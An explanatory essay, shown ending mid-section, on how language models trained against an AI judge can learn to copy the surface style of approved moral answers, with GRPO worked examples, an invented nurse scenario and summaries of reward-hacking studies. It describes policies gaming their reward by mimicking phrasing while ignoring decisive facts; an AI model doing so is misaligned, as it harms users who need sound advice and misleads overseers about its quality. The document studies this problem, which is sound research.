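# When AI models copy the style of approved examples to please an AI judge

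## What does it mean to copy the style of approved examples?

Developers usually train a language model in two broad steps. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it so that its answers are helpful, honest and safe. In the second step, another AI model, called the AI judge, often scores the answers, which people once did. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

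Developers can give an AI judge written principles for what makes a good answer, and they can add approved examples, which are highly rated answers shown to the judge or used to build it. The model trained on the judge's scores (the policy) can then learn to copy the examples' surface style, meaning their wording, layout, tone and stock caveats, without their moral substance, meaning the verdict, the reasons for it, and how it depends on the facts of the case. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a judge that uses approved moral answers and then swapped the styles of good and bad answers to measure the copying. The existing evidence comes from setups that share only some of these features.

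### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers. The judge gives each answer a numerical score. A training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on about 20,000 medical prompts. Their policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored them. They updated the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so GRPO reinforces the answer at 0.9, leaves the one at 0.6 roughly alone and discourages the other two. Because only the differences within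 the group matter, if all the answers reach the same verdict and one scores higher for its warmer opening, that round's entire update favors the warmer opening.

Developers usually add a brake. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

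KL divergence measures how much the trained policy's outputs differ from those of the starting policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized against the reward. If a policy used to open one answer in a hundred with a certain phrase and now opens half of them with it, that habit alone gives a KL divergence of at least 1.6 (in natural-log units). The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but it does not distinguish a change of phrasing from a change of judgment.

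The score in this objective is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality developers want. Style copying, where it happens, is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy without improving that quality. The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives the example of a boat race. If the reward is a poor proxy for racing well, a model can learn some other behavior that earns plenty of reward and never get better at racing.

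### Why moral answers need a judge

Grading a mathematics problem doesn't require this kind of judge, because a short program can compare the model's answer with the known one and return 1 or 0, but a question about whether to report a colleague has no known answer to compare against. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that open-ended tasks in general lack a ground truth, so researchers use language models as proxy reward models for algorithms such as GRPO. Moral questions are also difficult because people disagree about the answers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's public rules for model behavior, models often face situations with no single morally correct answer that everyone would accept, and more intelligence does not by itself settle which trade-offs to make.

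In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply the scores instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that this usually takes tens of thousands of human preference labels, too many for anyone to feasibly summarize what they jointly teach. Their alternative, developed at the AI company Anthropic, is the precedent for training on an AI judge's moral scores.

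### Constitutional AI

The method starts with a list of 16 short principles about harm, and it has two stages.

In the supervised stage, a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then told it to criticize its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. They ran four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts. Finally, they trained a fresh model to imitate a mix of the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

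In the reinforcement learning stage, the resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers as options A and B. The probabilities it gave to A and B became the label for that comparison. The researchers trained a preference model, which can score any single answer, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained the policy on the preference model's scores. The preference model is therefore the judge in this system, and it learned the constitution's principles only through the feedback model's choices.

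Bai and colleagues used examples at both stages. They described the human supervision as a set of principles together with a small number of examples for few-shot prompting (placing worked examples in a model's input ahead of the real task), and they called this combination a constitution. In the supervised stage, the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, and a few correctly formatted examples fixed that. In the other stage, the examples showed the feedback model how to choose. The follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), kept the same layout, with the worked examples placed above the principle.

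One of the original examples concerns a parent whose daughter has been in a fight and is hiding in her room. In the written-out reasoning, the better reply is the one that asks how old the daughter is, because her age affects the best approach. A model could learn from this that the child's age matters, which is a lesson about moral substance. But the winning reply also contains the words "it depends", so a model could instead learn that hedged replies win, and a single example doesn't settle which lesson the model should take. These examples teach comparison, and in some of them both options are poor, so they only partly resemble a set of approved answers. Manner was also an explicit target, since one principle calls for the response that answers in the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial manner". Some over-trained policies put stock reassuring phrases into their replies to most of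 the prompts designed to provoke harm.

Rubric-based training has since made the criteria more specific. A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, while a rubric lists criteria for the judge to check one by one and is often written for a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 rubric items for each question, using a reference answer. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

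### Why developers add examples to principles

Principles alone can be quite effective. Kundu and colleagues trained a model on AI feedback guided by little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity, and crowdworkers judged it almost as harmless as a model trained on principles aimed at particular harms. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control. They also saw a drawback in the short instruction, because it leaves important normative questions to an opaque AI model.

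Caputo draws on legal theory to argue for giving models examples. He argues that a model given a set of decided cases can look for the pattern that makes the decisions just and apply it to new cases, whereas a model told to be just and fair applies whatever those words roughly mean in its training data. He concedes that the model still needs some prior understanding of justice to read the cases at all, but claims that the people who chose the cases can better predict what the values will mean in practice. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes using such precedents during training to anchor how the model interprets a constitution.

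Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, worked out how to assemble a collection of this kind. They took 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, asked 20 legal experts which facts would change the appropriate response, and had GPT-4 write variants that differ in one of those facts. For example, a question about a mobile game company that sells user data became three, which differ in whether the company's advertisers also collect data and whether they share it. Members of the public would then judge which responses suit each variant. Because similar cases in such a set can call for different answers, a model can learn from it that facts matter, which it couldn't learn from a handful of good answers to unrelated questions.

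An experiment in medicine supports giving the judge a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested one judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 with nothing to compare it to, and another that scored it against a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. On a set of health conversations graded by physicians' criteria, the model trained with the first judge scored 23.9%, and the model trained with the second scored 31.7%. A model trained with a judge that used an item-by-item rubric derived from reference answers scored 35.9%. The second judge is close to the setup discussed here, but medical answers have facts to get right, and the experiment did not test for copied style.

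An example always conveys a style along with its content. OpenAI says the short sample answers in its Model Spec are meant both to make a key distinction clear and to demonstrate the desired style. Even lawyers, who have long training in separating the rule of a precedent from its incidental facts, find the line hard to draw, as Caputo notes. A judge model receives an example as one block of text, with no marking of which parts were the reason for its approval.

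### A constructed example

The following case is an invention, not a transcript from any model. A nurse writes that a colleague gave a routine painkiller two hours late during an emergency on the ward. The patient came to no harm, and the colleague has never slipped like this before. Should the nurse report it? The judge holds this approved answer:

> You clearly care about your patients and about your colleague, and this is a hard position to be in. On the one hand, hospitals learn from small errors only if staff record them. On the other, one slip that harmed nobody is no reason to treat someone as a danger. I would speak to her privately and ask her to file the incident report herself. If she hasn't by the end of the week, I would file it myself. Policies differ between hospitals, so it's worth checking yours.

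Now a different nurse asks whether to report a colleague who gave a patient the wrong dose. Again nobody came to harm. The nurse mentions that the colleague smelled of alcohol, was slurring her words, and is still on shift. The policy replies:

> You clearly care about your patients and about your colleague, and this is a hard position to be in. On the one hand, hospitals learn from medication errors only if staff record them. On the other, one mistake that harmed nobody is no reason to treat someone as a danger. I would speak to her privately and encourage her to file a report herself. If she hasn't by the end of the week, file it yourself. Policies differ between hospitals, so check yours.

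A plain answer, with none of the approved manner, would serve the nurse better:

> Tell the charge nurse now. Your colleague may be drunk and she is still giving out medicines. The incident report can wait until she is off the ward.

No sentence in the copied answer would be outrageous in another case, and the answer even recommends a report, so a judge checking whether it advises reporting would pass it. But it ignores the decisive fact that the nurse seems drunk. With the late painkiller, there was "no reason to treat someone as a danger", and a week's grace did no harm. There is such a reason when a nurse seems drunk, and waiting a week leaves patients at risk.

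### Good manner, copied manner and misread examples

Approved examples are meant partly to teach a good manner, so resembling one is not in itself a fault. Bai and colleagues say their method could be used to shape writing style and tone, among other things. A worried nurse may well take advice better after a kind opening, and the caveat about hospital policy is true. The best reply to the second nurse would probably keep some of the warmth and mention the charge nurse in the first line.

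A model copies the style of approved examples when it imitates how they are written instead of exercising the judgment behind them, so its answer stays the same when a decisive fact changes. Shan and Shao describe a similar problem in rubric training, where a model repeats the rubric's keywords, such as by announcing that it has ensured safety, without doing the reasoning behind them. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

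A judge can also misread its examples, which is a separate fault and can occur even when no model is being trained. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed language models a borderline refund, warranty or claim request beside three similar past cases. When they changed only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve", the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose by 39.1 percentage points. The largest Claude and GPT models in the study did not follow the recorded decisions, but the facts of the past cases still affected them, in the opposite direction. With the decisions removed, past cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, by 13 to 41 points. For example, weak hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no water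 at all. The study tested single decisions about commercial claims, not moral advice or the training of a policy, but its results make it unsafe to assume that a judge takes the intended lesson from an example. A judge given the painkiller answer might extend its leniency to the drunk colleague, or might be harsher on her than it would have been without the example.

Such an error starts in the judge, and training can pass it on to the policy. In the basic loop, the policy never sees the approved examples, only prompts, and it changes according to the judge's scores. If the judge gives the copied answer 0.9 and the plain one 0.5, each update makes the copied answer more likely, until it becomes the policy's habit. Even a careful judge doesn't fully prevent this. It might mark down the copied answer where it doesn't fit, but if the training prompts contain only sober colleagues and honest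 mistakes, the approved manner and verdict fit every case. The judge then has nothing to correct, and a policy that has learned one fixed reply scores as well as one that weighs the facts.

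## What counts as moral substance when people disagree about the answer?

The copied reply to the nurse is easy to call style without substance, because almost nobody would defend waiting a week while a drunk colleague gives out medicines. The case of the late painkiller is harder, because some nurses would file the report at once and others would talk to the colleague first. If substance meant only giving the correct verdict, one group's advice would have no substance, and somebody would have to decide which group that was.

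In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' judgments. They think this is a mistake except in extreme cases, because people disagree and different ways of combining their opinions give different "right" answers. They would rather ask models to be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society ask of each other. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

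### The verdict and the reasons

The verdict is the easiest part of an answer to check, but "report it" alone is too vague to distinguish the copied answer from the plain one. The verdict has to specify who should do what and how soon. Even then, a model can be right by luck if every case it trained on called for the same advice.

A judge can also require reasons. The copied answer gives two, one about recording errors and one about forgiving a harmless mistake. Both are sound as generalities and would earn credit under a rubric item about weighing patient safety against fairness to the colleague, but neither mentions the smell of alcohol. Mentioning such details wouldn't be enough, since a policy could call the slurred speech worrying and still advise waiting a week.

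Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this kind of detachment. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another language model sort more than 600 responses into Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to appealing to universal principles (stage 6). They found that 86% of the responses fell in stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a high-stage justification for a choice more typical of a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that alignment training causes it. The mismatch between justification and choice is better evidence than the uniform stages, because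 a stage is a coarse label, and two answers can both appeal to principles while picking out quite different facts.

The reasons a model states also depend on when it has to state them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models leaned towards duties and fairness when they had to reason before choosing, and towards outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. An explanation given after a choice may therefore be poor evidence of what produced the choice. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that had checked whether a model's justifications grounded its verdicts. In their view, a justification is worth having only if it expresses considerations the adviser would treat as binding in similar cases, which a single answer can't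 show.

### How the answer changes with the facts

We can test whether a reason affects the advice by changing the fact it rests on. If the second nurse's message left out the alcohol and the slurred speech, the advice should become less urgent. Adding to the original message that it is raining should not change the advice. The copied answer fails this test because it allows a week's grace with or without the signs of drunkenness. The test doesn't require a particular answer about the late painkiller. The nurse who reports every late dose and the nurse who talks to the colleague first can both pass, since both would go to the charge nurse about a drunk colleague.

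A model's answer should stay the same when irrelevant details are added and change when morally relevant ones do. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested the first requirement in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They took 1,000 short moral cases, added irrelevant material such as an emotional anecdote or an unrelated chat, and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features with and without it. They compared the lists using embeddings, which turn texts into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar values, so no judge had to rate the answers. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The models often listed more or fewer features when the irrelevant material was present, but the content stayed much the same. The researchers warn that a model producing generic, template-like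 text would score perfectly with no moral sensitivity at all. A policy that copies approved answers is close to such a model, and training can make a policy more consistent without improving its judgment.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how models' moral judgments change with context. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. Most of the shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios also shifted, but most strongly when a family member was involved, whereas most models shifted most when the consequences were explicit.

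Agreement on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of agreement on the shifts. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched people on only 35% of the originals, but its response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched them on 50%, but its response to family ties correlated at only 0.09. Correlations over 20 scenarios are rough, but these are enough to caution against inferring from a model's verdicts that it responds to the right facts.

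The family dilemmas also expose a weakness in the requirement, because some of the disagreement about the verdict becomes disagreement about which facts matter. Many people think they may break a rule for their own child but not for a stranger, while others think morality forbids such favoritism. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) concede in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual", although their experiments depend on the concept.

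People can even disagree about whether the way someone tells a story counts as moral substance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four models, about as many as rerunning the original text did. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Some of those flips may be reasonable, because a first-person confession and a neutral report can support different inferences about the narrator.

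A tester can avoid most of this disagreement by choosing facts that nearly everyone would call morally relevant, such as drunkenness on a hospital ward, or irrelevant, such as the weather. The test then can't show how a policy handles kinship and other contested facts, but a policy that ignores drunkenness on a ward has failed by anybody's standard.

### Moral competence and acceptable output

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral competence from output that merely looks acceptable. As Zhu and Lazar describe it in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the roadmap holds that current evaluations show at most moral performance, not the competence that would justify deeper confidence in a model.

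*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: spotting the relevant features of a case, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what information is missing. On 12 published vignettes, human raters judged six models at least as good as ordinary people at all five. The researchers then wrote new vignettes that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did worse than ordinary people at spotting what mattered. These models are old, and the researchers admit that differences in style may have swayed the raters.

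Zhu and Lazar think the pessimism has gone too far. They reanalyzed MoReBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge checks a model's analysis of a dilemma against a rubric written by professional philosophers. Strong models usually score between 60 and 75%. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89% of what the human rubrics contained, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72%. On another 100 dilemmas, chosen to favor the humans, there were 2.26 considerations that only the models listed for every one that only the philosophers listed.

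They then investigated why ordinary answers score so much lower. They matched 5,181 pairs of human and model rubric items that make much the same point, and scored both items in each pair on the same answer. The answers satisfied the model's item 89.4% of the time and the human's 81.4%. The human items often had extra conditions. One required an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a German shepherd, while the matching model item required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and the setting. Finally, they used language models to find and rewrite the human items that were too closely tied to one line of argument, 44% of the total. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

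This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they use them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the human rubrics' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the measure hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Broad items are also the easiest to satisfy with a stock answer. One original item required the point that refusing medication leaves the therapist with no clear way forward, while any discussion of the practical implications satisfies its replacement. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. A model trained against a judge could know that a drunk nurse endangers patients and still have learned to write replies that score well.

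### Is manner part of morality?

There is a serious objection to treating tone and caveats as surface, as the discussion has so far. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to let doctors stop treating her dying mother. "No, the treatment had stopped working" may give the right verdict for the right reason, but it is still a bad answer because it ignores her grief. Admitting doubt can also be a duty when an adviser doesn't know enough to be sure. Snoswell and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, say that people who disagree show respect by justifying themselves to one another. If so, the way they justify themselves is presumably part of that respect.

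The rubrics in Zhu and Lazar's study also give weight to such things. Items about epistemic humility, such as acknowledging uncertainty, appeared only in the models' rubrics 829 times and only in the philosophers' 285 times. The counts for dignity were 50 and 4. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of what the models added, such as advice about how to reason, may not count as a substantive moral consideration.

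A defender of the distinction can reply that a caveat is part of the substance when it depends on the facts of the case. Both the approved answer and the copied one end by telling the nurse to check her hospital's policy. In the painkiller case, the policy could settle whether a late, harmless dose needs a report, so the caveat bears on what she should do. If she had written that her hospital requires a report for every late dose, the answer should leave the caveat out. In the other case, no policy could make it acceptable to leave a drunk nurse on shift, so the same caveat is only a matter of style.

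There is some evidence that models' hedging doesn't always follow the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" and tentative ones such as "perhaps" in the models' explanations. Retelling the same conflict in the third person shifted the balance towards confident words, but only by about one word in 1,200, and some of that shift may have come from changed verdicts.

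The reply works well enough for the grieving daughter. Condolences belong in nearly every answer about a death, but a model that also offered them after the mother recovered would only have learned a phrase. "I have only heard your side of this" is a harder case. If a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother, the sentence is honest and important. But it is true of almost every request for advice, and only the brother's own account would make it unnecessary. A model that adds the sentence to every answer would therefore write the same words as one that adds it because the brother's account is missing.

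The caveat has affected the advice if the rest of the answer holds back from blaming the brother, but not if the next line condemns him. Some courtesies, such as thanking someone for their trust, are always appropriate and never alter the advice. Asking whether they depend on the facts can't settle whether they are substance, and reasonable people may differ about them.

### A working criterion

For the purpose of testing a policy, moral substance consists of:

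- the verdict, including who should do what and how soon, which must fall within the range that reasonable people could defend;
- the reasons that support the verdict, tied to the facts of the case;
- the way both change when a fact that nearly everyone thinks relevant changes, and hold when a fact that nearly everyone thinks irrelevant does.

A caveat or a gentle tone counts as substance if it depends on the facts of the case or changes the advice. Otherwise it is style. When people disagree about which of the two a phrase is, the tester should put it in both of the answers being compared, so that it can't decide the result. To check whether something depends on the facts, the tester needs at least two versions of each case, one with the decisive fact and one without it.

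## How does training turn a judge's taste into a model's habit?

A tester can compare a model's answers to both versions of a case, but a training algorithm receives only a single number for each answer. That number mixes what the answer advises with how it sounds.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

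score = true quality + style bonus + noise

The style bonus is the part of the score the judge adds for features such as length, flattery or a favorite phrase. Noise is the random part of the score, which would change if the judge scored the same answer again. When a model is reward hacking, its average bonus rises during training while its average true quality stays flat or falls.

For moral answers, "true quality" has to mean the score a judge would give if it considered only moral substance, and nobody can observe that score directly. The sum is also a simplification, since a judge might overlook a missing fact only when the answer sounds careful, but it is good enough for working through a step of training.

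### One step of GRPO

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the nurse whose colleague gave a painkiller late. All eight give the same sensible advice for the same reasons, and the judge scores that advice 7 out of 10. Two of the answers also end with a caveat that sounds like the approved example, and the judge raises their scores to 7.5 for it. The average of the eight scores is 7.125.

GRPO subtracts this average from each score. In its original form, it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces the answer or, if negative, discourages it.

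- Distance from the average: +0.375 for the two answers with the caveat, −0.125 for the six without.
- Sample standard deviation: √[(2 × 0.375² + 6 × 0.125²) / 7] ≈ 0.231.
- Advantage: 0.375 / 0.231 ≈ +1.62 with the caveat, −0.125 / 0.231 ≈ −0.54 without.

Now let the judge add only 0.05 for the caveat. The distances shrink to 0.0375 and 0.0125, but the standard deviation shrinks tenfold too, and the advantages are again +1.62 and −0.54. The size of the bonus cancels out. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the general rule: when a group contains only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many answers got each. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so the rule fails for bonuses about as small as that constant.)

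In mathematics training, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight attempts were right, each right answer would also get an advantage of +1.62, so GRPO would push the policy toward the caveat as hard as toward the solution of a difficult problem.

Without the bonus, the policy would have learned nothing from this group, because eight equal scores give eight advantages of zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. Some training methods discard silent groups, but they would keep this one because the bonus makes its scores differ slightly. A judge's slight preference for a style can therefore produce a full-strength update toward that style.

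The policy can also learn to give up substance for style. Suppose the caveat replaces a useful sentence about when to file the report, and the judge deducts 0.3 for the omission. The answers with the caveat still score 0.2 higher, and the smaller margin doesn't reduce their advantage, which is still +1.62.

When the habit has spread to six of the eight answers, those six get an advantage of +0.54 each and the two without the caveat get −1.62 each. Once all eight carry the caveat, the bonus raises the average by the same amount as every score, so the advantages fall to zero. The reward then neither favors nor discourages the caveat, and only the KL penalty, if the developers use one, still works against the habit.

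### When answers differ in more than style

The cancellation is exact only when the answers don't differ in any other way. Suppose the judge scores the substance of eight answers at 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10, then adds 0.5 to each of the two 7s because they include a caveat. Those two answers each get an advantage of +0.19, while the best answer gets +1.43, so the policy learns mostly about substance.

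Noise has a similar effect. If the scores in the tied group also vary at random by about half a point, a bonus of 0.5 is worth roughly +0.7 on average, and a bonus of 0.05 is worth less than +0.1. But the bonus always favors the caveat, while noise favors it in some groups and counts against it in others, so the effect of the bonus accumulates over thousands of prompts. Noise also does harm when training selects the highest scores.

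A judge's taste therefore matters most when the judge sees little difference in substance between answers. This may be common in moral advice, because a capable model often gives the same advice eight times in a row, and a judge can also miss a real difference. If the judge overlooks the slurred speech of the nurse who seems drunk, it sees the copied answer and the plain one as equal in substance and chooses the one in the approved style.

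Image generators also show this effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that reward models often give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt, and that dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the gaps. Training with one reward model made the images unnaturally dark while the scores kept rising, and training with another oversaturated the colors. They instead compare the images in pairs and reward each for its share of wins. This protects against small scoring errors, but a judge that consistently preferred the caveat would still rank the answers containing it first.

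In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how weak a judge's preference can be and still pass to the policy. They made a judge favor one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The policy wrote only lists of invented syllables or numbers, and its reward was based on the probability the judge model assigned to each list. It never saw the judge's instructions or any mention of elephants. After 80 training steps, the researchers compared it with an otherwise identical policy trained under a judge that favored a different animal. In 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, animals and type of list, the policy's own preference had shifted toward its judge's animal. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

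One explanation for the transfer is covariance. The policy's preference changes if the lists that score above their group's average tend to be the ones that become more probable as that preference grows. The same reasoning applies more simply to a caveat, because the judge's taste concerns words in the answer itself.

The effects were small. Kim and Choi illustrate the scale with a shift that changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful combinations the animal the policy named hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The study is good evidence that scores alone can pass a judge's taste to a model, but it doesn't show that every faint taste will visibly change the model's behavior.

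### Training without the division

Some methods leave out the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the average. In the tied group, a bonus of 0.5 then gives advantages of +0.375 and −0.125, and a bonus of 0.05 gives advantages a tenth as large. Bay and Yearick show that another common method, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, gives the same result up to a constant factor. Training with these methods still favors the caveat, but the effect is smaller when the judge's preference is weaker.

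*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the reward strongly favored a fixed template, GRPO was consistently the method most resistant to reward hacking, while RLOO stayed vulnerable. The paper's explanation is that normalizing rewards within the group dilutes extreme ones.

The two findings are consistent because the division shrinks large differences as well as enlarging small ones. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that the division limits every advantage. In a group of eight, an answer's advantage can't fall below about −2.47, whatever the penalty. If an auditor catches one copied answer and scores it minus a million, the other seven get about +0.35 each, including any copies the auditor missed. So the division offers some protection against a blatant exploit with a huge reward, but it makes a slight preference among similar answers more dangerous.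 Approved phrasing is more likely to earn a slight preference than a huge reward.

### Which habits take hold first

The caveat could spread only because two of the eight answers already contained it. If the policy never writes a phrase, the phrase can't earn a bonus, however much the judge would overrate it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction. They define a pattern's exposure as a product:

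exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one and returned a reward of 1 or 0. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually right, but its results did not affect the reward. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematical work.

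The untrained policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to reinforce. The researchers therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning, where each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that each kind appeared once at each one. This let them separate the effect of how often the policy wrote each kind from the effect of how easily that kind fooled a judge.

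The 36 main runs comprised 24 in which four judges each trained all three versions on hard problems and on easy ones, nine in which three other judges trained them on hard problems only, and three control runs with no planted patterns. The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern by the judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone would have been correct in 6 of those runs, and by the policy's rate of production alone in 2. Lyu and colleagues later did six runs with just two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of these rates gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

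A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model that judge was built from (93.3%) in only one. The researchers twice used a rule to block the winning pattern, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps before the policy exploited another pattern.

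Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. With scores of 1 and 0 in groups of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If q is 2/8, this gives the +1.62 of the caveat example. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so an accepted fake had an advantage of +1.7 to +2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only +0.7 to +0.8. A pattern also gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers, which is much easier when most of those are wrong.

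These runs used one small model and planted patterns, and the 12 successes started from only three versions of the policy. They still test the causal claim directly, because the researchers set how often the policy wrote each pattern.

### From mathematics to moral advice

The multiplication should carry over to moral answers, because it follows from how reinforcement works and has little to do with mathematics. The quantities would differ, though, because language models already write plenty of sympathetic openings and stock caveats without anyone having to plant them.

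A judge's mild bias toward a common style may matter more in training than a strong bias toward a rare one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model uses an approved-sounding opening in 30% of its answers, and that the opening earns an undeserved reward one time in ten. With the 256 answers per step that Lyu and colleagues used, that gives an exposure of 7.7 undeserved rewards per step. A phrase that appears in 1% of answers and earns an undeserved reward nine times in ten would give 2.3. In their main runs, no pattern spread rapidly from an exposure below 1.92, though that threshold is specific to their setup.

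Ethics has no rule-based checker to measure the judge's error, but an auditor could estimate it from clear cases such as the drunk nurse.

The finding about hard problems applies only partly to moral cases. There, the counterpart of a hard problem is a case whose decisive fact the policy usually misses. If none of eight answers deals with the nurse's drunkenness and two have the approved style, those two score highest. But the judges in this experiment gave only 1 or 0, so a fake could never score higher than a correct answer. A judge that gives 7.5 to one good answer and 7 to another can also reward style on easy cases, where every answer has the right substance.

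### Biases planted in a judge

The experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues come closer to moral advice, because their judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric. In their setup, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), one copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B gives each answer a clean score between 0 and 1. A second copy checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, and the reward goes up by 0.5 if it does. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, learns from the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately and can see when they diverge.

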